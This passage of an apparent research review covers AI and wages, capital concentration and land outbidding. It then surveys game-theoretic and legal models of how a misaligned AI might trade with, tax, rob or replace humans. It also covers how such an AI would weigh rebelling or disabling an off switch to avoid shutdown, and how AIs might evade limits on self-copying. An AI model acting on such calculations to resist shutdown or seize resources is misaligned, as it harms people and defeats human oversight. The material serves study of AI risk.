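He accepts that innovation could outpace scarcity for many years, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, but argues that it can't do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In an economy of humans alone, a falling wage stops near subsistence, because starvation shrinks the workforce and makes labor scarcer. If AIs can do all the same work, the wage can keep falling until it only just covers an AI's running costs, which might be far less than it costs to feed a person.

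This is a good case that wages would eventually fall if AIs kept multiplying, but it is much weaker evidence about when. Barnett's one-in-three guess for the next 20 years depends on how fast AI workers, factories and technology grow relative to one another, and a calculation about the next 30,000 years can't settle that.

### Models in which wages hold up

Several recent models give workers better prospects. Most of them leave out land or keep some work that AI cannot do.

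Autor and Kausik argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) that a falling labor share usually raises wages. Workers who get 50% of an output of 150 earn more in total than workers who get 60% of an output of 100. For a given amount of capital per worker, they find that wages peak at a certain labor share, and they estimate that the actual share is above that level in the United States and all 11 other industrialized countries they examined. By their estimate, the falling labor share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. But once the share drops below the level at which wages peak, more automation lowers wages. Their proof also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling labor and capital doubles output, which would not hold if land were scarce.

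*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) puts limits on this hopeful case. In its model, the effect of AI depends on σ, a measure of how easily AI can replace workers. The labor share falls if σ is above 1, but wages fall only if σ is above 1/α, where α reflects the weight of ordinary capital in production. If α were one third, wages would rise at any σ below 3. If AI could replace workers completely, σ would be infinite and wages would fall.

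*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) divides workers into three groups. The wages of workers whom AI can replace fall during the transition, then stabilize as a fraction of GDP and start growing again. Workers who help produce AI gain throughout, and so do workers needed to make final goods, whose pay rises in step with GDP. The last two groups do well because production in the model always requires them, so the model describes an AI that still depends on people.

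The near-term forecasts in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* also assume that plenty of human work remains. In its "extreme" scenario, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, and pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than without AI. Employment shifts toward all other occupations, where pay grows faster than it would without AI.

Even if AI could do everything, compute might stay scarce enough for people to earn something. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) gives three conditions for human workers to be displaced as horses were. AI must be able to work without a person, there must be more compute than work for it, and turning new needs into tasks that AI can attempt must cost too much to be worthwhile. Suppose a solved problem is worth $1 and AI solves 90% of those it tries. If preparing a problem costs 50 cents, businesses keep preparing them until compute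 rents for 40 cents, and people earn something because their work saves compute. If preparing one costs 95 cents, businesses don't prepare any, compute becomes free, and everyone less able than the AI loses their job. Garicano thus provides a test that Smith's argument lacked, for whether new uses for compute would appear fast enough. But even if they do, that only guarantees a wage above zero.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives an example in which six coders working together earn 1.49 each. When six writers join the economy, the coders form mixed teams with them and earn 4.13 each, without getting better at coding. Teams of people with different skills can therefore outperform an AI that is better than the average human. This advantage may not last if AI copies coordinate so well that bigger firms always produce more per worker, because huge AI firms could then suddenly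 displace human ones. The example also assumes that anyone without a job receives a fixed income of 0.25, so nobody in it can starve.

People might also prefer goods that other people make. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell shows that even a mild taste for human work could keep the labor share high. He imagines a consumer whose satisfaction from K machine-made goods and L units of human work is

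u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much total satisfaction as human work. But as they become plentiful, each additional one adds almost nothing, and their price falls faster than their quantity rises. With one unit of human work, the labor share is 9% when there is one unit of machine-made goods, 52% when there are five and 99% when there are ten.

Trammell doubts that this would happen in practice, because other things, such as beaches, will also stay scarce, and people compete for some goods, such as legal services and weapons, however many there are. Enjoying human work also takes time, and people pay to avoid sitting through most movies. He adds that a single owner who never tires of acquiring more could push the labor share to zero. His example is a philanthropist who turns capital into happy artificial minds, but an AI that kept acquiring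 computing power without limit would have the same effect.

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which a fixed amount of money circulates, and buying from somebody who rarely buys from you leaves you with less to spend. With two traders, neither buys from the other unless doing so at least doubles what a dollar gets them. When some AIs are much more powerful than everyone else, weaker agents stop buying from them and get nothing from them. People could then go on trading among themselves as if the AIs weren't there. The model also assumes that traders divide their spending in the same proportions forever, and it leaves out land, some of which a separate human economy would need to keep.

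### Living on capital

If wages collapse, people could still live well on what they own. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that full automation will push wages down, perhaps below subsistence, but still make most people vastly better off because they also have income from investments and other sources. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work and so benefits if people believe the prediction. The prediction could still be right, but that depends on who owns the capital.

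In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect ownership to become extremely concentrated. They think Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns was wrong about the past. Capital needed workers to use it, so as the rich accumulated more, the return on capital fell and wages rose. A third hammer, for example, is of little use to someone with two hands. But if robots can do the work, extra capital stays productive and nothing pushes wages up. Capital's share of income, historically between 20% and 40% in rich countries, then climbs toward 100%.

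Many people would have little to live on in such an economy. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or more debts than assets, and the poorer half own about 1% of the public stock held by households. About half of the poorer half's assets are real estate, mostly their own homes, and Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house almost the worst asset for profiting from automation. The price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might be worth far more if AI companies wanted it for solar panels.

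They don't think poor countries would catch up either. These countries have grown quickly by importing machines for workers who had few, but this stops helping when nobody needs the workers. Natural resources wouldn't make up for it soon, since they earn only about 5% of world income.

People can get richer even as their share of wealth falls. Suppose people own 99% of all wealth, AIs own 1%, and both earn a 30% return each year. People spend two thirds of their returns, so their wealth grows 10% a year, while the AIs reinvest everything. Through reinvestment alone, the AIs own half of all wealth in about 28 years and 99% in 55 years. By then people have about 189 times as much wealth as when they started, and they are much better off if the price of what they buy has stayed the same.

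Trammell and Patel assume that people own the AIs. One reader of their essay commented that AIs will probably end up owning the capital, because rapid change creates new kinds of capital and AIs will know more about what to buy. This is supported by the essay's own argument that whoever starts out richest, saves most, takes the right amount of risk and best commits to doing so will end up with nearly everything. An AI that could own property and had long-range plans would have an advantage in all of these except starting wealth.

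Other replies questioned the scenario as a whole. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complained that the debate conflated several issues, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions, some of them absurd. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, responded in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. According to Slashdot's summary, *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he finds it contradictory to imagine an AI that dominates everything while property laws stay the same. He also expects people to find new kinds of valuable work, as they did when farming stopped employing most of them. His first objection is more serious here, because shares provide no income if nobody honors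 them.

### Outbid without a theft

Even if AIs make only legal, voluntary contracts, people could lose access to food and housing if somebody richer wanted the same land. A farmer who rents a field for $2,000 a year might face an AI company that can earn $50,000 a year from solar panels on it. The company offers the landlord $10,000 a year, the landlord accepts, and the field stops producing food. If this happens to enough fields, food prices rise until some people can't afford to eat.

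Energy works the same way, because people need it for heating, transport and fertilizer. *Four scenarios of job reducing AI* describes how workers who spend much of their budget on land and energy can no longer support themselves if someone finds better uses for these resources and drives up their prices faster than wages rise. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, models humans and machines as two populations that draw on the same fixed supply of land or energy, each growing at a rate that depends on how much its members consume. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, expect superintelligent entities to command a growing share of scarce resources and push ordinary humans below subsistence.

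A person's survival depends on how fast their income grows compared with their subsistence cost. If income grows 5% a year and subsistence cost grows 8%, purchasing power halves in about 25 years. Someone who starts with ten times what they need to live on falls below subsistence after about 82 years. Starting with a hundred times what they need only doubles that time.

People's share of wealth begins to matter when they buy things in fixed supply, such as land, because the amount they can buy is roughly proportional to that share. In the example with the patient AIs, suppose land prices rise in line with total wealth. After 55 years people have 189 times as much money, but land costs almost 19,000 times as much, so they can afford about a hundredth of the land they could before. A smaller share does no harm when people buy things that factories can make more of.

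The larger the share of world income that goes to natural resources, the less of them people's income can rent. If people received 0.1% of world income and spent it all on natural resources, they could rent about 2% of the world's resources at today's prices, with resources earning 5% of income. If land earned 35%, as in the formula above, they could rent only about 0.3% of it. Trammell and Patel think the resource share may stay low for a long time but will presumably approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. People's money would therefore buy the most resources early on, before land and energy become the main limits on growth.

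Cheaper manufactured goods don't necessarily make land dearer. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows that it depends on how much people spend on the automated goods in total. In his model,

total rent = (β/γ)(M − E)

where M is the resources available to the economy, E is spending on automated goods, and β/γ says how much people value the scarce good compared with other consumption. Suppose M is 100 and β/γ is 1. If automation cuts spending on automated goods from 40 to 20, people have more left to bid for land, and rents rise from 60 to 80. If the goods become so attractive that spending rises to 55, rents fall to 45. So AI might lower rents for a while. But in Song's model nobody uses land to produce the automated goods. When AIs need sites for data centers and solar farms, they bid for land too, and the fall in rents could easily turn into a rise.

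Owning land protects people from being outbid in a way that money does not. If you own enough land to feed yourself, you can keep farming it whatever it is worth to others, or lease it out at a rent that rises with the price of food. In Song's model, a person's share of the scarce good is a weighted average of their share of other purchasing power and their share of the land. With equal weights, a group with 1% of the other purchasing power and half of the land uses about a quarter of all the land and chooses to rent out the rest of what it owns.

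### What could be done

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a high, progressive tax on capital. It would slow growth, which in an automated economy depends on saving, and it would work only if countries coordinated, since investors could otherwise put new money into low-tax countries. At a 5% return, an investor who did this with all new money would take about ten years to hold twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. At a 100% return, one year would be enough. The country that attracted the most capital might also outgrow the rest of the world and be able to ignore sanctions. Trammell and Patel think heavy taxes on large inheritances would do less damage, because people care less about money they leave to heirs than about money they spend themselves.

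Governments could tax land and other natural resources instead, since owners can't move these abroad or produce less of them. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if an input in fixed supply eventually limits growth, all the gains from technology go to its owners, and governments can tax those gains without distorting the economy. Trammell and Patel object that such a tax can't raise more than the resources earn, which is now about 5% of income. Both are right, because the tax would raise little while land was plentiful and a lot once land was scarce enough to push wages down. In the formula with a thousand times as many workers, land rent comes to 31 times the economy's original output, enough to make every human rich.

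Shared ownership would give people an income without an annual fight over taxes. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing its returns. This assumes that compute stays profitable. In Song's model, a fixed supply of compute eventually earns almost nothing as its productivity rises, unless compute sets a hard limit on how much AI can produce. People would also have to keep their shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments may need to cap spending to stop people from using up the assets that they and their heirs will depend on forever.

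Song finds that people are generally at least as well off with cash as with goods that cost the same, since they can buy what they like. But a cash payment that grows more slowly than subsistence costs offers little protection from being outbid. A guaranteed amount of food, energy and living space would not lose value this way if the government had the land and power plants to supply it, or enough revenue to keep buying those goods.

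Other proposals are meant to protect wages. Korinek and Suh find that reserving enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. They also find that slowing automation could benefit workers considerably, though the loss of output grows over time. Both measures require businesses, or AIs acting for themselves, to pass up profitable opportunities.

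Limits on AI's use of land and energy, which Smith came to favor, deal with outbidding most directly. Suppose the law in the land example reserves a fifth of all land for human workers and lets AIs use the rest. Wages in the reserve fall by about 43% because people have less land to work with, but they would fall by 91% without the reserve. Income from the land leased to AIs could more than make up the difference if people shared it.

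Keeping the reserve would be the hard part, because a landlord inside it could earn about 36 times as much by leasing to AIs as by leasing to people. The law would therefore have to restrain human owners as well as AIs. If the AI workforce grew to a million times the number of people, the ratio could exceed 3,000.

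## Game theory: when does a stronger party trade instead of steal?

A law that reserves land for people will last only if anyone strong enough to break it expects to lose by doing so. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that would be true. The answer depends largely on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff one period later is worth now. With a discount factor of 0.9, 10 units next period are as good as 9 now. Patient agents have a discount factor close to 1.

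### Stealing from people who can hit back

Henry Thompson analyzes four games in which humans own zinc and a misaligned AI wants it. At the start the humans have a government strong enough to punish the AI, and by the end they have almost no defenses.

In the opening game, the AI either buys the zinc or steals it, and the humans then decide whether to punish a theft. Punishing means taking the zinc back and imposing a penalty, such as a fine, a cap on the AI's electricity or the loss of a security deposit. The AI would most like to steal without being punished, but it would rather buy than be punished. The humans punish only if they would lose less by punishing than by accepting the theft. The AI can predict this, so it buys the zinc if they would punish a theft and steals it otherwise.

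Suppose the zinc is worth 8 to the humans and they lose 5 by punishing the AI. They would punish the AI for taking all the zinc, but if it took only half, they would lose 4 and be better off not punishing it. Thompson accepts that people may tolerate some theft, as societies tolerate some crime. An AI that kept each theft small could still take a great deal over time. But a real government that expected more thefts would have reason to punish the first one even at a loss, and that reason is missing from a game played only once.

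The punishment must also leave the AI worse off than it already expected to be. Salib and Goldstein point out that AI companies have good reason to delete or retrain a misaligned system anyway, so threatening it with deletion does little to deter it. This is partly why they argue for letting AIs own property, which would give the AIs something to lose.

### Rival AIs

In the second game, no government can punish the AI, but equally strong AIs control the neighboring areas. The game now repeats forever, and in each period the AI can buy zinc, steal all of it, or skim (take only some of it). If it ever steals everything, people move part of their production to a rival's area and never bring it back, so the AI collects less from then on. If it cares enough about later periods, it skims, and people keep their production in its area.

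In Thompson's model, AIs never buy anything, because he ranks the payoffs so that even an AI whose people have fled gets more by force than by trading. He calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs compete by taking less. People do better than if they lost everything, but they live on what their ruler leaves them.

The threat to leave works only if people have somewhere better to go. Thompson assumes that a rival AI would steal less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is kinder. If every AI stole equally, people would gain nothing by moving. They would also have to leave their farmland and ore behind, so the AI they left would lose only their skills, and if it mainly wanted their land, it might prefer that they go.

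### One AI with a lasting stake

In the third game people cannot leave, either because the AI has no serious rivals or because the rivals work together. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a ruler who expects to go on collecting from the same people has a reason to keep them productive. If the AI takes everything, people have little reason to produce much in the next period, but they keep producing if it takes only a limited tax.

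Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything now, s the smaller amount it can take in each later period if it does so, and T the tax it could collect every period instead. With a discount factor of δ, taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ) and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 10, T is 4 and s is 1, the condition becomes 9δ ≥ 6, so the AI taxes if its discount factor is at least about 0.67. At a discount factor of 0.5, taxing is worth 8 and stealing is worth 11. At 0.9, taxing is worth 40 and stealing is worth 19. The choice between skimming and stealing in the second game follows the same formula.

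How well people live under the tax depends on how much it discourages them from producing. Suppose they would produce 16 units if the AI took nothing, and 16(1 − t) if it took a share t of their output. The AI collects the most by taking half. People then produce 8 units, give up 4 and keep 4. If they needed 5 to stay alive, the AI could lower its share to 44% and still collect about 3.9, only slightly less than before. But if people kept working just as hard however much it took, the AI would collect the most by leaving them only what they needed to survive.

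Thompson adds that the AI might gain by limiting its own power. If it promised a fixed tax rate, a cap on its share or a fair hearing before it took anything, people might invest more, and it could collect more from them later. Human rulers have sometimes limited themselves in this way. But it would be hard to make the promise believable when nobody could punish the AI for breaking it. People would still be protected only by the AI's interest in future taxes, as they were before the promise.

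### Payment in advance

The last game is played only once, so the AI has no future taxes to protect. This could happen if many AIs had a weak claim on the same people and none could count on coming back. People now choose first whether to produce a lot of zinc or only as much as they need. If they produce a lot, the AI takes it. If they produce little, there is almost nothing to steal, and the AI must either leave them alone or pay now for zinc they will make later. Thompson took the idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

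Let E be the deal's value to the AI and I be what it could gain by ignoring people and doing something else. Because the zinc arrives later, the AI pays in advance only if βE ≥ I, where β is its discount factor for the delay. If the deal is worth 6 and the alternative is worth 3, β must be at least 0.5. If the alternative is worth 5, β must be at least about 0.83. An AI with better alternatives is therefore less likely to accept a deal. If it declines, people still live on what they produce themselves.

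Thompson argues that people would keep their side of the bargain, because otherwise the AI would take what little they had. But his payoffs leave out the work people save by breaking their promise. If producing the zinc costs them 3 and the AI could take back only 2, they would do better to keep the advance and produce nothing, so an AI that foresaw this would not pay it.

The strategy also requires that people be free to stop working. An AI strong enough to take everything they own could probably force them to produce more by threatening to hurt them. Thompson separately argues that a patient AI would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could extract from them. This would give the AI a reason to avoid pointless cruelty, but no reason to support people who are too old or ill to produce more than they consume.

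### Is human output worth preserving?

Thompson uses these games to argue that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, welcomed his paper when he first circulated it, calling it a rare formal model of the danger from AI and a start on a literature, though not the final word.

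In the fourth game, people can't punish the AI or leave. Even a short-sighted AI ignores them, because people who produce only what they need aren't worth robbing. This holds only if the AI wants what people make. If it wants the land they live on, producing less won't protect them.

Thompson argues in a footnote that human output would have value because of comparative advantage. As in the trade examples, this argument holds if chips limit what the AI can produce, but not if the AI is short of the land and energy that people use. Yudkowsky similarly argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that Native Americans' labor was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on.

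Bees are a more hopeful example. People could wipe them out, as *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* points out, but have good reason to protect them because crops need pollination. A useful species can therefore survive despite being much weaker than humans. But hives take up little room, and farmers have no cheap machine that does the same job. If they had one, they could farm the same fields without bees.

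Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would try harder to find a way to pay if the harm were worse. But if the AI wanted nothing they had, it is hard to see what they could pay with.

### Replacing the taxpayers

Suppose the AI in the third game can also spend 20 once to remove people and put machines on their land. The machines yield 6 a period, compared with 4 from taxing people, so replacing people is worth 6/(1 − δ) − 20. The table compares this option with stealing and taxing.

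| Discount factor | Steal | Tax | Replace | Best choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 11.0 | 8.0 | −8.0 | Steal |
| 0.67 | 12.0 | 12.1 | −1.8 | Tax |
| 0.80 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | Tax |
| 0.95 | 29.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 | Replace |

An impatient AI robs people, a moderately patient one taxes them and a very patient one replaces them. Replacing people becomes better for the AI than taxing them when its discount factor exceeds 0.9, because the extra 2 units a period are then worth more than the initial 20. Patience therefore protects people only if keeping them is the AI's best use of the land, energy and materials they need. If they could pay a tax of 6, replacing them would not be profitable however patient the AI was.

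As machines get cheaper, the range of discount factors at which people are safe shrinks. If replacing people cost 10 instead of 20, the AI would replace them at any discount factor above 0.8. At a cost of 6, the safe range disappears, and the AI either robs people or replaces them.

If a period is a year, a discount factor of 0.95 means accepting an annual return of about 5%. So in this example, an AI would need no more patience than an ordinary long-term investor to choose to replace people.

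Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He thinks this patience favors people, but it might hurt them if the AI could replace them. Even an AI that expected to live forever could act impatiently if the economy grew fast enough. If it could double its resources every year by investing them, a unit next year would be worth only half a unit now. Its discount factor would be 0.5, and in the table it would seize everything at once and invest the proceeds.

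The AI would still have some reasons to keep people. If it had empty land nearby, it could put its machines there and keep taxing people. It could also be safer to keep people, who are weak, than to replace them with machines capable enough that they might stop obeying. The economist Joshua Gans argued in 2018 that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips might choose not to seize everything because it couldn't control the AIs it would need to send. Thompson mentions this argument but assumes that his AI is strong enough to control its helpers.

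### Patience before and after a takeover

Patience looks more dangerous if people can still switch the AI off. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns one unit in every period it runs. In each period there is a chance p that humans shut it down for good. The AI can avoid this by paying a one-time cost to take control, after which nobody can stop it. With a discount factor of δ, taking control pays if it costs less than

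δ/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − δ(1 − p))

The first term is the value of running forever from the next period on, and the second is the value of continuing under human control. If δ is 0.99 and p is 1%, the difference is 99 − 50.25, so the AI would give up almost 49 periods' earnings to take control. If δ is 0.9 and p is 10%, it would give up fewer than four. If δ is 0.5, it would not rebel even with a 50% chance of shutdown in every period and no cost beyond the lost period, because losing that period's earnings outweighs removing the risk of shutdown.

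One proposal is to train AIs to care only about the near future, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a short-sighted AI with power over people would take everything at once. Both arguments can be right, because short-sightedness makes an AI less likely to fight for control but more dangerous if it gets control without a fight, for example if people gradually hand it most of the economy.

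In Saklakov's model, the AI rebels to avoid shutdown and gains no other resources by winning. If there is no chance of shutdown, it loses by rebelling. If the AI values each period's earnings at 99% of the previous period's, it would give up as much as 8 periods' earnings to take control when the chance of shutdown per period is 0.1%, 49 when it is 1%, and 90 when it is 10%. Fear of a rebellion can therefore make one more likely, because people who fear it become readier to shut the AI down, which gives the AI more reason to rebel. Saklakov argues that no stable peace is possible if the AI has nothing to lose by rebelling, because people who know this will try to shut it down first.

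He assumes that a rebellion always succeeds. At the other extreme, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that an AI might rebel with only one chance in fifty thousand of winning. In that post, a human can make 100 cat videos a day, and the AI could make 50,000 with the same energy. But by the post's figures, trade saves the AI enough energy for about 50 videos a day, which it would lose if the rebellion failed. The break-even chance of winning is therefore about one in a thousand.

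The AI would need far better odds if it had more to lose. Suppose it already makes a million videos a day with its own energy and would lose those too if a rebellion failed. It would then need about a 95% chance of success. An AI with a lot to lose should therefore be cautious, unless people's energy is worth far more than what it already has.

### Two sides that can destroy each other

Salib and Goldstein study AIs that are strong enough to threaten humanity but not strong enough to be sure of winning easily. Their model has two players, humans and AIs. Each can either attack, by trying to disable the other for good, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Shutting down or retraining an AI counts as an attack by humans. The table shows the AI's payoff first and the humans' second.

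| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Peace is worth 6,000 in total and war only 2,000, because fighting destroys resources. But if humans leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. So whatever humans do, the AI does better by attacking, and humans face the same choice. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Its only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would change on its own, is war.

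The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values. Salib and Goldstein assume that the winner can take what the loser had and that attacking is easier than defending. If a one-sided attack brought only 2,500, neither side would want to attack a peaceful opponent. Better defenses could therefore make peace possible even without trade.

Salib and Goldstein then let the two sides trade. An AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing time, under a contract that a court would enforce. Each side gains 3 from every trade, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a one-sided attack.

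Peace is now an equilibrium, because a side that expects the other to keep trading earns more by trading than by attacking. But war is still an equilibrium, even though both sides prefer peace, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by continuing to trade. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stick to the plan.

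How much trust they need depends on the value of trade. Let V be what each side earns from peaceful trade and q the chance that the other side keeps the peace. Trading is the better choice if

q > 1,000/(V − 4,000)

After 1,667 trades, V is 5,001, and each side must be 99.9% sure that the other will stay peaceful. The required confidence falls to 50% if V is 6,000, which takes 2,000 trades, and to 17% if V is 10,000. Peace is therefore safe only when it is worth a good deal more than a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein expect it to be worth far more, and they see legal rights for AIs as a way for humans to signal peaceful intentions.

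That trust may be hard to build. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) gives three reasons present-day AI development doesn't support a cooperative equilibrium. Even developers cannot read an AI's goals, AIs have no reason to believe that humans are looking after their interests, and AIs have no recourse when humans break a deal.

### How many trades are enough?

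Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that cooperation takes more rounds to win out. That is true only for very patient players. If each trade is worth 3 and the discount factor between trades is δ, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. At 0.999, the trades are worth at most 3,000 in total, however many rounds there are.

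How demanding 0.9994 is depends on how often the two sides trade. With one trade a day, it corresponds to a yearly discount factor of about 0.80, which most long-term investors would meet. With one trade a week, it corresponds to 0.97, which many would not. Trade has to bring in at least (1 − δ) × 5,000 a year, where δ is now the yearly discount factor. An AI with a discount factor of 0.95 would need 250 a year from trade, or 5% of what it could gain by attacking. An AI that could double its money every year would have a discount factor of 0.5 and need 2,500.

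The model also treats the prize as a fixed sum, but seized land and power plants would keep producing. If they yielded 6 each period forever and trade yielded only 3, greater patience would make the AI value both more highly without making trade the better choice. Only the resources used in an attack and the risk of attacking would deter the AI. This is the same replacement problem as before, but in a model where people can fight.

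Another assumption that favors peace is that a successful attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, no matter how much it has already earned from trade. In reality, an AI that had earned 5,000 from trade could then attack and end up with 10,000. Only the value of future trades would then deter an attack. In their appendix, Salib and Goldstein analyze a game of three rounds in which each trade is worth 4 and a successful attack is worth 10. Three trades bring in 12, so trading is better than attacking. But if an attacker could keep the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds, attacking in the third would bring its total to 18.

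A known end to the trading would cause similar trouble. Salib and Goldstein note that the main game has a cooperative equilibrium only if the number of rounds isn't fixed in advance. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would do better to attack than to go through with it. Expecting that, they would attack one trade earlier, and so on back to the first. An AI that could predict when human work would stop being useful to it might reason the same way.

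### When the AI gets too strong

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power and illustrate why with a bargaining example. Suppose a war between an AI and people would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has a 50% chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 95%, it could expect 76% from fighting and would accept peace only if people kept less than 24%. If it could win for certain without destroying anything, it would have no reason to leave people anything.

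Salib and Goldstein argue that only an extremely powerful AI could ignore what it would lose in a war. It would need cheap weapons that left the world's resources intact and worked before people could destroy anything valuable. AIs near human level would find it hard to get such weapons, but a superintelligence might succeed. Salib and Goldstein reply that even a superintelligence might prefer peace, but only while human labor stays valuable to it, since otherwise it would have no future trades to lose.

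People could try to keep war damaging for the AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off switch that works some of the time, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. But Saklakov's formula implies that an off switch people might use at any moment gives a patient AI a reason to disable it. A system that worked only after an attack would be better, because it would make rebellion more damaging for the AI without threatening a peaceful one. People would have to convince the AI that they would use the system only in response to an attack.

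Trade could also change the balance of power, because an AI could spend its profits on weapons or on improving itself. Salib and Goldstein propose making its legal rights conditional on doing neither. If such rules failed, people might have reason to attack while they still could. Suppose people earn 250 a year from trade and expect the AI to become unbeatable in ten years and then attack. Ten more years of peace would earn them 2,500, while a successful attack now would earn them 5,000. The AI could do the same calculation and decide to attack first.

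## Legal argument: would AIs uphold property rights that protect humans?

In game theory, a stronger party keeps the peace only while it expects attacking to leave it worse off. Some writers think the law could keep this true of AIs even after they stopped needing human work. If AIs owned property and settled their own disputes in court, they might not want to damage the legal system by robbing anyone, including humans.

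### Law or values

Robin Hanson made an early version of this case in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law To Values*. Most of his students told him they wanted future robots to be weak, short-lived and low in status, while most of the experts at a workshop he attended thought the important thing was to give robots the right values. Hanson compared the choice to picking a country to move to. He argued that people would want a country that valued their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft in check, and that nobody would look for a nation of short, sickly people or choose one by its answers to a survey of values.

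Hanson thought that once robots were far more capable than people, the choice would be more like picking a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need the locals to respect their property. He expected people to live comfortably on their "retirement income" if robots used the same law with people as among themselves. That condition matters because a country whose courts protected only citizens would be a bad place for foreigners to retire.

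Retirees also have protections that humans might not have against AIs. Young people could vote to take retirees' savings, but they expect to grow old, many of them love their parents, and organizing the seizure would be difficult. AIs may not age or have parents, so the difficulty of organizing might be the only one of these protections that remains.

The Foresight Institute praised the post in a note also titled *Prefer Law To Values*. One reader objected that engineers who could make robots obey the law could presumably give them other values too. Another said the law would have to prevent any single AI from seizing central power.

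A longer reply, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, granted that shared values would be better in principle, since having the whole world economy want to please you is better than trading with it. But it argued that when outsiders don't understand an agent's plans, they can check whether it has broken a simple rule more easily than they can check its values. An inspector, for example, can find out whether a company gives its workers toilet breaks, but not whether its policy on breaks is the best one for everybody. The reply made an exception for an AI that takes control of everything almost at once, because nobody else could enforce a rule against it, so its values would matter most.

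### Which rights AIs would have

Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue for harm. Contracts let each side trust the other to deliver. Without property rights, anyone could confiscate what an AI earned. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the assets of the merchants it imprisoned. The merchants' creditors could not recover their loans, so foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones. If AIs could not sue, people could threaten to damage an AI unless it accepted their terms.

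By itself, a right not to be shut down would give an AI less reason to preserve the legal system than a right to make contracts would. Protection from shutdown benefits the AI at its owner's expense, so the AI would have reason to doubt that people would keep honoring it. Because a contract benefits both sides, both have a reason to preserve the system that enforces it.

Salib and Goldstein would withhold three other rights for the sake of human safety:

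- **Self-improvement.** An AI could quickly become much stronger than people. If people expected this, the AI could no longer trust them to keep respecting its other rights.
- **Reproduction.** An AI can copy itself as easily as a person copies a file. AIs could soon outnumber people, and many copies of the same AI might find it easy to act together.
- **Privacy.** An AI could develop dangerous abilities in secret. War is also more likely when each side misjudges the other's strength.

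They take no firm position on whether AIs should be able to vote. AIs without votes might worry that governments would tax away everything they earned, but few governments do this to foreign companies, which can't vote either, because it would destroy the gains from dealing with them.

The withheld rights are among those an ambitious AI would want most. For example, an AI searching for prime numbers could search faster with more copies of itself and better software. People would therefore have to enforce these bans against agents with money, lawyers and a strong reason to evade them.

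Matthew Barnett makes a related proposal in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He expects AIs with their own goals to appear before any AI is strong enough to take over. Such AIs might try to escape or ask for legal freedom. If people respond only with tighter control, he argues, AIs will have reason to hide their goals, and mistrust will escalate on both sides. If an AI that wanted paperclips could own property, it could earn money and buy them openly. Barnett would keep some controls, and he thinks people would lose little from the policy if AIs turned out to share human goals, because the AIs could donate their income to people.

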